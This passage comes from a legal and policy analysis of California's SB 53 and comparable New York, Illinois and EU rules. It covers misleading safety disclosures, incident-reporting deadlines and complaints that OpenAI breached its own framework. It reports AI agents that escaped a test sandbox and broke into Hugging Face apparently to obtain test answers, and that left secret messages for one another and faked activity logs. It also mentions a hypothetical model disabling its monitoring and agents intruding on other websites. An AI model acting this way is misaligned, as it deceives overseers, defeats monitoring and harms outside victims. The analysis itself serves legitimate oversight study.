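Both securities cases assume that the reader is an investor deciding how to vote or whether to buy or sell. The readers of a system card include a hospital choosing a model, a researcher deciding what to test next, an official considering an inquiry, and residents who make no decision about the model. SB 53 does not specify whose judgment counts. The legislature's findings mention "the government and the public", which does little to narrow the range of readers.

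The choice of reader could decide the case. An ordinary member of the public might not know what a capability threshold is and might overlook the missing test, while an official who works on biological weapons would see its importance. The informed reader seems the better fit for a technical document about catastrophic risk. Otherwise a developer could escape liability for a false technical claim because few people would have understood it. Developers would object that experts care about almost everything, so nearly any error would become material and system cards would fill with the trivia the court in *TSC* wanted to avoid.

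Under California's Unfair Competition Law, courts ask whether a statement is likely to deceive the members of the public it addresses. The state invoked that law in November 2026 when it sued OpenAI over an attack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's assurances about its safeguards misled "both OpenAI's customers and the public". According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified. A ruling on how the public would understand such assurances could guide later cases under SB 53, although the two laws are worded differently.

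### Half-truths and silence

The complaint is that Northfield's passage describes four tests but omits a fifth, although every sentence in it may be true. Securities law treats an omission differently depending on what the company did say.

The Supreme Court explained the difference in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored liquids, including a high-sulfur fuel oil. An international rule was about to limit the sulfur in ships' fuel, but Macquarie did not discuss it in its public filings. When the company later announced that demand for its storage had fallen, its share price dropped about 41 percent. Moab, an investor, argued that a separate securities regulation had required Macquarie to disclose the trend and that its silence was therefore fraud under Rule 10b-5.

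The court unanimously disagreed. The relevant part of the rule covers half-truths, which are true statements that mislead because they leave out something important. It does not cover pure omissions, where a company says nothing on the subject. The court gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake. Telling his parents only that he had dessert is a half-truth, while not mentioning the cake at all is a pure omission.

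Northfield's sentence looks like a half-truth. The company chose to describe its biology tests and draw a conclusion from them, and most readers would assume that the conclusion took account of all the results. If the system card had no passage on biology, the fifth test would not contradict anything in it.

Northfield might answer that "significant" is a matter of opinion, and that its scientists sincerely thought the fifth result was a fluke. In *Omnicare* (2015), another securities case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about how they reached it. The court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that believes a bad result was a fluke can avoid the problem by reporting the result and its reasons for discounting it.

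None of these decisions binds a California court interpreting a California statute. Rule 10b-5 also expressly mentions omitted facts, while SB 53 refers only to a "misleading statement". A statement can mislead through what it leaves out, so the act probably covers half-truths, but complete silence is hard to call a statement.

A duty to be complete must therefore come from a separate source. In *Macquarie* the court pointed to another securities statute, which makes companies liable if a registration statement omits a fact "required to be stated" in it. The closest equivalent in SB 53 is the "compliant document" clause, together with the required summaries of risk assessments and their results. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis of the bill, described the duty as covering "the results of any risk assessments". Under that broad reading,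 a report that leaves out the fifth result is noncompliant even if no sentence in it is misleading.

Before the bill passed, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked the legislature to soften this clause by focusing enforcement on "material failures to comply" and giving companies at least 60 days to correct a violation. The enacted text does neither. A court may infer from this that lawmakers wanted the clause to be strict, although courts are often cautious about reading meaning into requests that a legislature did not adopt.

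Northfield could still describe the fifth test as exploratory research outside its framework, because the required summaries cover only assessments that the developer conducted "pursuant to" that framework. If a court accepted this, the report would contain everything the act requires, and the state would have to rely on the half-truth argument. A fixed list of required results would leave less room for this defense.

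### Honest mistakes

The good-faith exception depends on whether the people behind a statement believed it and had adequate grounds for it. Suppose the employee who wrote "We found no significant risk" had never heard of the fifth test. She believed what she wrote, but the biology team knew it was wrong, and the act does not settle whose belief counts as the company's. Even if a court considers only the writer's belief, it must still decide whether it was reasonable to publish the sentence without asking the biology team for all its results, and a careless company would probably lose on that question.

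Northfield's own procedures would be useful evidence. If its framework requires the testing team to approve the summary and nobody asked the team, the omission would be hard to call reasonable. A court might also compare Northfield with other developers, since SB 53 encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practices. But if every company relies on the same weak test, common practice will make a poor disclosure look reasonable.

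A statement may also become false after publication. Northfield might learn in June that a sentence it published honestly in March was wrong. SB 53 requires another transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model. It doesn't settle whether leaving the old statement online counts as making it again.

There is a case for the exception. One objection in the LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* is that the ban encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, even in interviews and blog posts. Without the exception this incentive would be stronger, because a scientist who gave an honest but mistaken estimate could expose her employer to a fine. The required documents limit how much a large developer can leave unsaid, but it could still stop making voluntary remarks, and outsiders would find it hard to notice what it had decided not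 to say.

Employees are the most likely source of evidence about what a company believed, and according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, they can now report false statements about a framework. They need only reasonable cause to believe that there was a violation. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that late amendments removed contractors from these protections. If an outside biologist hired by Northfield to run the fifth test reported the missing result, SB 53 would not protect her.

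### The framework as a binding rule

Because a large developer must comply with its own framework, it in effect writes a rule that the state can enforce against it. If Northfield skips a promised test once, the Attorney General doesn't need to find a false statement or argue about materiality, and the good-faith exception does not apply.

This is a real change. The expert group that Governor Newsom convened before SB 53 observed that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without violating any existing law. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, relied on the new duty in 2026 when it alleged that OpenAI had not followed its framework. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that what counts as a violation of a framework "remains legally unclear". Much depends on how the company words its promise:

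| Northfield's framework | If it releases one model without outside testing |
|---|---|
| "Outside evaluators will test every model in its final form before release." | Clear breach |
| "We will use outside evaluators where appropriate." | Breach only if a court finds that testing was appropriate for this model |
| "We may involve outside evaluators." | Probably no breach |

Suppose Northfield releases eight models a year and expects to miss one test because of a tight deadline. If it promises that it "will" test each model, it risks one violation a year, with a maximum penalty of $1 million in California. If it changes "will" to "may", it faces almost no legal risk, although it tests the same models. The fine would matter little to a company with $20 billion in turnover, but a lawsuit that gives the state access to its internal messages would be serious.

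Vague language also helps companies defend against claims that they made false statements. In securities cases, courts often dismiss complaints about general assurances such as "we take safety seriously", which they call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on them.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticizes voluntary safety policies because the labs design and unilaterally revise the commitments, define the risks and select the evaluation criteria. SB 53 makes such commitments enforceable but largely leaves these choices with the companies. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a policy paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the act does not require developers to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk they identify in a deployed system. A developer would presumably have that duty under the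 act if its own framework included it.

The act sets some limits on how little a company can promise. It requires the framework to cover all ten topics and defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols". An attorney general could argue that a list of things the company "may" do is not a protocol, so the document is noncompliant.

The duty to publish material changes within 30 days creates a public record when a developer weakens its commitments, but the delay also gives the developer a possible defense. If someone accuses Northfield of skipping a promised test, it might claim that it had dropped the promise internally three weeks earlier and still had time to publish the change. The state would reply that Northfield must comply with the framework the public can read. The statute's text supports that reading but does not quite settle the question.

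Defenders of this approach reply that readers can see a weak promise and criticize it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that outsiders can score frameworks and track whether practices improve or get worse with each update. If one company publishes detailed thresholds or hires outside auditors, its competitors can't easily claim that doing so is impractical. Investors and business customers can also use the comparisons to judge their own exposure. Anthropic made a related argument in its letter supporting SB 53, warning that without the law, labs could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete.

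The reply is fairly convincing for frameworks, because readers can see whether a developer wrote "will" or "may". Even then, its strength depends on whether customers, investors or lawmakers act on what they read. It is less convincing for transparency reports, because readers can't see the results that a company left out. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that model cards vary so much in detail that some models can falsely appear safer than others. A developer that reports five tests with one bad result may look worse than a competitor that reports only two good results.

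### Redactions

A document can also have gaps that the law allows. SB 53 permits redactions only where they are "necessary". That should require more than convenience, but the developer applies the test itself and needs no approval before publication. The Attorney General could later challenge a redaction by arguing that the document does not comply without the missing passage.

The governor's expert group found that companies can publish general details about risks without undermining security, but should handle details of specific vulnerabilities carefully and first warn those who can fix them. On that view, Northfield could withhold the name of a pathogen and the steps the model explained, but would find it much harder to justify hiding that the model crossed the danger threshold. Trade secrets are more difficult, because a company may have a genuine commercial reason to conceal its testing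 methods, even though an outside scientist would need them to judge whether the results are reliable.

The three business groups argued that developers should be exempt from disclosing sensitive information, rather than having to justify each redaction. This argument has some merit, since even a description of what is missing can help an attacker. SB 53 partly addresses the concern by limiting the duty to describe a redaction, so readers may sometimes learn very little about what the company removed.

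The text around a lawful redaction can still be misleading. Suppose Northfield withholds the fifth result and notes that it has removed one biological test for reasons of public safety. Readers then know that something is missing, but if the company still writes "We found no significant risk", it is using the redaction to hide the fact that makes the sentence misleading. The act lets a developer remove information, but that permission does not cover false reassurance about what it removed.

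To prove this, the state would need the unredacted original, and SB 53 does not give the Attorney General an automatic right to see it. In the OpenAI case, the California Attorney General alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office to share information, according to CBS News. SB 53's permission to redact does not mention subpoena responses, so other law determines how much a company may withhold from investigators.

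## When is an incident report late?

A deadline can be hard to enforce, even though counting days seems easier than proving that a statement is misleading. To prove that a report came late, an official must first establish that the event was a critical safety incident and on which day the developer knew about it. Two incidents involving OpenAI in 2026 showed how much both points can be disputed.

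### The clocks

| | Deadline | What starts the clock | In force in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | "discovering the critical safety incident" | Yes |
| New York | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | No, from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | No, from January 1, 2027 |
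| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Becoming aware that the model was involved | Yes, but fines only from August 2, 2026 |

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) starts the reporting period when a company discovers a critical safety incident, but does not define "discovering". A company can discover an event without realizing that it meets the legal definition of such an incident. Northfield's safety staff established on March 3 that a model had been disabling its own monitoring, and the company reported this on March 30. Suppose its lawyers concluded only on March 16 that the event fit the definition. Northfield would argue that it discovered the incident that day and reported it 14 days later, within the limit. The state would count from March 3, which would make the report late at 27 days.

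Northfield would have a harder time in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly tied the reporting deadline to "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", so the deadline depends on what a reasonable company would have believed given the known facts. If the staff had those facts on March 3, the report was due on March 6, whatever the lawyers concluded later.

The text from the New York State Senate counts the deadline from a developer's formal determination that an incident occurred or from its reasonable belief that one did, without specifying which applies when they fall on different days. A developer might claim that it can choose the later one. But it could then always postpone its formal determination, which would make the reasonable-belief trigger pointless, so a court would more likely count from whichever came first.

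All three states also have a 24-hour limit for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. An imminent threat to money or data does not trigger this limit. Within that time, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, which may differ from the office that receives ordinary reports.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which is a standard. The Code of Practice turns it into four rules:

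- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights

These deadlines also apply when a provider only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. A provider can often tell that its model was involved before it understands why, so this rule leaves it less room to delay reporting until it reaches an internal conclusion. The provider still has to decide whether a breach is "serious". It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

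A California report must give the date of the incident but not the date the developer discovered it, although the 15-day deadline runs from discovery. The Illinois list of required items also omits the discovery date. If a report arrives 60 days after the incident, the office cannot tell from the required items whether it is late.

### Was the Hugging Face attack a critical safety incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to get the test answers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

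Under SB 53, the only state act in force at the time, the attack had to fit one of the four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No: no known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Probably not: limited financial damage and no mass casualties |
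| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | No: OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody is known to have been injured |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

California's Office of Emergency Services concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later added that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement identifies which part of the definition the attack failed to meet.

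One possible reason is that the attack began in a test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the act "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's exclusion is narrower. It covers deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) made this point in July and considered the requirement that the deception occur outside such an evaluation arguably met. The exception is sensible, because without it researchers who deliberately provoke deception in a laboratory would have to report every success.

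Arnold and Llerena were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and it was not yet clear from public accounts whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

Evidence on that point emerged in late August, after Snow had testified. Mission Local reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log is hard to describe as anything but deception aimed at monitoring, so the case for a mandatory report is stronger on this element than it was at the hearing.

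Arnold and Llerena thought the remaining element, the increase in catastrophic risk, was the hardest to satisfy. An autonomous cyberattack counts toward that risk only if it could contribute to harm on the scale that SB 53 sets. An attorney general could argue that the agents engaged in the same type of conduct on a smaller scale, and that their doing so against a real company demonstrates a higher risk than a laboratory score does. OpenAI could reply that a break-in with limited losses is far from a disaster. It could also argue that nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat, so "materially" has to exclude most of them.

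The state's conclusion on this last element is defensible, but it depends on a judgment about future danger, and the four items in a report would hardly help anyone make that judgment. Arnold and Llerena object that the duty to report arises only once a developer knows how dangerous an incident was, although reporting is meant to help officials find that out.

A developer that files a report must also list the reasons the incident qualifies. In the deception category, it must state that its own model demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A company that expects lawsuits will hesitate to make that statement, and an uncertain definition gives it a defensible reason not to make it.

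### The same facts under other laws

The result would probably have been the same in New York and Illinois, despite their shorter deadlines, since Arnold and Llerena found that all three states define a critical safety incident identically.

The RAISE Act as first signed might have covered the attack. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes its reporting duty as covering an event that provides "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A developer would still have had to assess the risk, but the deception element, which much of the argument in California is about, would have mattered less. The March 2026 amendment replaced that version before it took effect.

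State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have covered the incident. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

The EU Code fits the facts better than any of the state acts, because its five-day category covers a serious cybersecurity breach without requiring injury or deception. OpenAI knew of its models' involvement by July 21 at the latest, so a report under the Code would have been due by July 26. However, OpenAI could argue that the Code goes further than the law, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident lists harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment, but not a cybersecurity breach as such. One of the models was also unreleased, so the Commission would have to establish that the EU duties already applied to it.

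### How high should the threshold be?

A high threshold has some advantages. AI agents often cheat on tests, so if every failed safeguard counted, a small state office could receive more reports than it can read. Drafting legal notices can also take engineers away from containing an incident.

Arnold and Llerena answer that the state reports are so short that a wider definition of an incident would add little work. They would include model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. For most incidents, they would accept slower deadlines, with a simple notice first and a full report once the developer has dealt with the problem.

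Their argument is strongest for incidents with a victim outside the company. The current definition mostly covers events that officials would hear about anyway, since a model that kills people or causes $1 billion in damage will be in the news. Smaller intrusions can stay hidden for months. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover that event or similar ones at Anthropic and Meta.

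Developers can still report such events voluntarily. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal open to companies and the public, so a victim such as Hugging Face could file a report itself. But the company could describe only what it saw on its own systems. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

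### When did the developer know?

Even if SB 53 had covered the attack, nobody outside OpenAI could have said with confidence when the 15 days began. Counting from July 21 gives a deadline of August 5. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, however. If those signs amounted to discovery of an incident, the deadline passed long before the company announced anything. If they were only scattered warnings that nobody had connected, the 15 days probably began in July.

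METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organizations, examined the agents' behavior from June 26 to July 13. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how effectively the company had responded, including whether it had acted appropriately on what it knew and when. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, called this an "open question" in an interview with Mission Local. A late-reporting case would depend on these facts.

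A second case, involving OpenAI and an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, shows how much the starting point matters. The access took place in June 2026, OpenAI became aware of it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on September 10. The table applies the American and European deadlines to those dates. The first two dates are given only by month, so the count of days is a range. The confirmation date is invented to show how a later starting point would change the result.

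| If the clock starts at | Days until September 10 | 15 days (California) | 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | Five days (EU Code, cyber breach) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event, in June | 72 to 101 | Late | Late | Late |
| Awareness, in August | 10 to 40 | On time only from August 26 | Late | Late |
| Confirmation, say on September 8 | 2 | On time | On time | On time |

The same notice could therefore be more than three months late or well within the deadline. In California, the result would depend on the exact day in August and on whether "discovering" means noticing the access or confirming what had happened. In New York and Illinois, it would depend on when the known facts supported a reasonable belief, which could be the first day of awareness or some days later.

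These dates serve only to test the reporting deadlines. An intrusion that injures nobody would have to meet SB 53's deception test before any deadline applied. Telling the Australian government would not satisfy a duty to tell California's Office of Emergency Services.

A reporting deadline that runs from the event would be the easiest to enforce, because the date is usually in the logs. But it would penalize a company for failing to report an incident it did not know about, even if the model had concealed it well. Counting from confirmation avoids that unfairness but lets the company control its own deadline, since it decides how quickly to investigate and when to call the incident confirmed. Counting from awareness is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves open whose awareness counts, because an engineer may read an alert weeks before anyone on the legal team hears about it.

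It also gives a company a reason not to read its alerts, because the clock doesn't start until someone learns the facts. SB 53 limits this risk indirectly, because a large developer's binding framework must cover how the developer identifies critical safety incidents. If Northfield promises to review every high-severity alert within a day and leaves one unread for a month, the state can allege a breach of the framework without proving when the company discovered the incident.

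### The four-day rule for public companies

US securities regulators faced a similar problem with hacking. Under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, a public company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. The four days run from when the company determines that the incident is material, not from when it discovers the intrusion. A company that made this decision on Friday, September 4, 2026 would have had until September 11, because Monday was a public holiday.

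The four days start late because a company often can't tell on the first day whether an intrusion matters to investors. To keep it from postponing that decision, the company must decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. So the four-day deadline is a rule, but a standard governs the period before it. If OpenAI had been subject to the same test in the Medicare case and had decided on September 4, notice on September 10 would have been on time. The dispute would have been over whether it should have decided in August.

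Unlike the SEC rule, SB 53 does not require a company to decide promptly whether an event qualifies. If a California court read "discovering" to mean the company's own conclusion that an event qualifies, a developer could postpone the deadline by postponing that conclusion. That is a good reason for a court to prefer the earlier date. New York and Illinois are stricter than the SEC because their reporting periods can start before the company has decided whether the event qualifies. With only 72 hours to report, developers will sometimes file a thin or mistaken first report, and the acts do not require them to correct it.

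### Proposals to widen SB 53

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California on August 21 to strengthen it. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants the act to require monitoring of frontier models for serious incidents during training or evaluation. OpenAI would define these incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

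This definition would cover the Hugging Face attack without any need to argue about deception or catastrophe. The word "could" suggests it would also cover some failed attempts. But it would not obviously cover a model that sabotages its developer's own safeguards, or one that destroys another company's data without exposing any of it.

SB 53 already requires reports about incidents from internal use, and the attack fell outside that duty because of how the act defines an incident. For incident reports, the new category would therefore matter more than the reference to models in training, provided that lawmakers added the category to the reporting duty as well as to a new monitoring duty.

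Technology executive Darren Kimura said in an interview for *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that smaller competitors may find such safeguards harder to afford. OpenAI itself has described its new controls as costly. That objection applies mainly to monitoring and security, because sending a short report about a known break-in costs very little.

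OpenAI made its request ten days before the Legislature's 2026 session ended, which left almost no time for a bill. The gap apparently remained in November, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to ensure. A wider definition would bring more events under the 15-day limit, but the office would still have trouble telling which reports were late unless lawmakers also defined "discovering" and required developers to report the date of discovery.

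## What has happened when someone alleged a violation?

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator was known to have imposed a penalty under a frontier AI transparency law. SB 53 had been in force for 11 months, and the European Commission had had the power to fine model providers for four months. The New York and Illinois acts had not yet taken effect. The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over four model releases. California had also sued OpenAI, but under laws much older than SB 53.

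| Who acted | Allegation or finding | Law | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midas Project, February 2026 | OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own policy required | SB 53, duty to comply with a framework | OpenAI's policy and safety report | No known official action |
| Midas Project, September 2026 | OpenAI gave three releases no risk tiers | SB 53, duty to comply with a framework | OpenAI's framework and system cards | No known official action |
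| California Attorney General, November 2026 | OpenAI misled the public about its testing and failed to contain its agents | Unfair Competition Law; public nuisance | Includes OpenAI's own accounts of incidents | No ruling yet |
| European Commission, December 2025 | X, the social network, broke transparency duties for online platforms | Digital Services Act | X's website, advertising archive and terms | €120 million fine |

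### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI published its SB 53 framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For most of them, OpenAI defines three tiers of rising danger. In the weapons category, a Tier 1 model offers little more help than a search engine. A Tier 2 model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A Tier 3 model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

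*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported on September 14 that the Midas Project had looked for these tiers in OpenAI's major releases since May and found none. The releases were the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so the group counted at least three violations.

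OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings in system cards and safety frameworks. It also pointed to its Preparedness Framework, an older safety policy it had used to evaluate the models. Under that policy, it rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that had just come to public attention when OpenAI's agents escaped.

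The group made this allegation by reading OpenAI's framework and searching three system cards for a tier. It needed no subpoena or informant, and anyone can repeat the check in an afternoon. The check was possible only because OpenAI had named the categories and tiers in advance.

Few promises in these documents can be checked this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company it assessed below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The companies often set thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and attached no measurable condition. Without one, an outsider can't show that a company crossed a threshold.

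Readers of a system card can easily see when a tier is missing, but not when the stated tier is wrong. Under OpenAI's definitions, a Tier 2 model for loss of control can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, while a Tier 1 model deceives only in narrow situations when heavily prompted. If OpenAI had written "loss of control: Tier 1" in Astra's system card, the complaint about that category would no longer have applied, even if the correct rating was Tier 2. Challenging the rating would then have required the test results.

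### What did OpenAI actually promise?

The framework is less definite than the allegation suggests. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which lets it leave some out. It defined no tiers for harmful manipulation because it considers its approach to that risk exploratory. It also did not explicitly say that it would publish the tier it assigned to each model.

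Other sentences have no such qualification. OpenAI wrote that models in scope undergo evaluations before deployment to estimate whether they have reached a new tier, and that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. A court would have to read these sentences together with the hedge. OpenAI's best argument is that the hedge applies to all of them. The state would answer that a company can't describe a step as part of its process and then treat it as optional for every major release.

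OpenAI could also claim that it assigned the tiers internally but didn't publish them. That would answer the charge that it ignored its framework, but OpenAI would then have to explain why its "Model Report" could omit them. OpenAI records the results of its risk assessments in this report, and its framework identifies it as the transparency report that SB 53 requires. That report must be public and must summarize the results of assessments made under the framework.

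A third defense is that the Preparedness Framework ratings give readers the same information as the tiers. For cybersecurity this is fairly convincing. OpenAI's Tier 3 describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help, which is close to what "critical" means in the older policy. A reader who knows that Astra is rated "critical" therefore already knows most of what a tier would tell them.

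The defense is much weaker for loss of control, if the Midas Project is right that the older policy doesn't assess that risk. OpenAI wrote in the new framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. It warned that most of its tiers for this risk "remain exploratory", but it could still have reported a tentative tier. This is the strongest part of the complaint. The manipulation claim is the weakest, because OpenAI defined no tiers for manipulation and California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention it. OpenAI appears to have included the category for the EU's Code of Practice, which the new framework is also meant to address.

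Even if the claim succeeded in full, OpenAI would owe little in fines. The maximum is $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $9 million if a court counts each missing tier in the three categories that have tiers. The company could avoid the same claim in future by adding a short table to its system card or by deleting the tiers from its framework.

### The earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

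The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February 2026 about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The new framework did not exist yet, so the complaint concerned the Preparedness Framework. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI classified as "High" in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend.

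Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the allegation on behalf of the Midas Project, the group that made it. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its framework.

OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, although it called the wording "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify in the safety report that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It added that the model had completed its full testing and governance process.

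Gallagher objects that OpenAI admits it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. If so, the safeguards depended on a condition the company could not reliably check. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also concluded that the original wording was not ambiguous.

A judge would probably first ask whether the older text could support OpenAI's reading. If so, the safety report only clarified the promise, and OpenAI kept it. Otherwise, OpenAI changed the promise when it released the model. In that case, OpenAI might argue that the safety report met the company's duty to publish framework changes. The state would reply that a note in one model's report is a poor substitute for an amended framework.

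The two complaints therefore differ in what an outsider could establish. In February, the two sides read the same sentence differently, and only a court could settle what it meant. In September, the tiers were plainly missing, and the remaining question was whether OpenAI had to publish them. Gallagher points out that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model is released.

In an early October press release on its OpenAI investigation, the California Attorney General's office said it was monitoring the broader AI industry's compliance with California laws. It did not mention the Midas Project's complaints. This silence is hard to interpret because prosecutors often don't comment on possible investigations.

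### Which promises are binding?

OpenAI now has two safety policies, and only the newer one is its framework under SB 53. OpenAI wrote in it that the older policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. That makes a repeat of the February complaint harder, because breaking a promise in the older policy would no longer clearly violate the act. The ban on misleading statements would still apply. If OpenAI claimed to have followed the Preparedness Framework when it hadn't, the state could argue that it had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

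Anthropic has also separated its legal framework from its main safety policy. According to Gallagher, shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. She describes the compliance document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. By her account, that commitment was never part of the legally binding document, so the company could drop it without breaking SB 53.

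Gallagher sees this as companies minimizing what the law can hold them to. But there's a reasonable argument for keeping strict promises out of a binding text. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If a dangerous test result forces a company to pause while its rivals continue, its staff have a motive to judge the result less dangerous. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. The argument applies mostly to promises to pause, because a company that only has to publish a tier loses far less by reporting a high one.

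Precise promises can also lead to disputes about what they cover. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI pledged not to deploy a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI answered that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

Google had made a less exact promise to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on the older model. Google later said that it had run more evaluations and that they confirmed the update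 was safe. The Midas Project could show that performance had jumped, but it could not check what Google had tested.

### States turn to consumer law

California's case against OpenAI arose from the July attack on Hugging Face, which the state's Office of Emergency Services had found not reportable under SB 53. Other states acted before California sued, and they also relied on general laws. In a joint letter to OpenAI dated August 4, State Attorneys General (2026) wrote that the company may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. In a statement about the letter, the Iowa Attorney General called OpenAI "vague in its public response".

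Alabama has no equivalent of SB 53, yet its questions went much further than anything a developer must put in a California incident report. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, issued under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, contains 16 requests. They include:

- all materials on how and when OpenAI discovered or became aware of the intrusion
- every safety measure it used in the testing, with the related documents
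- the name of every employee, officer or agent who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing
- documents on any other unauthorized intrusion by an OpenAI model

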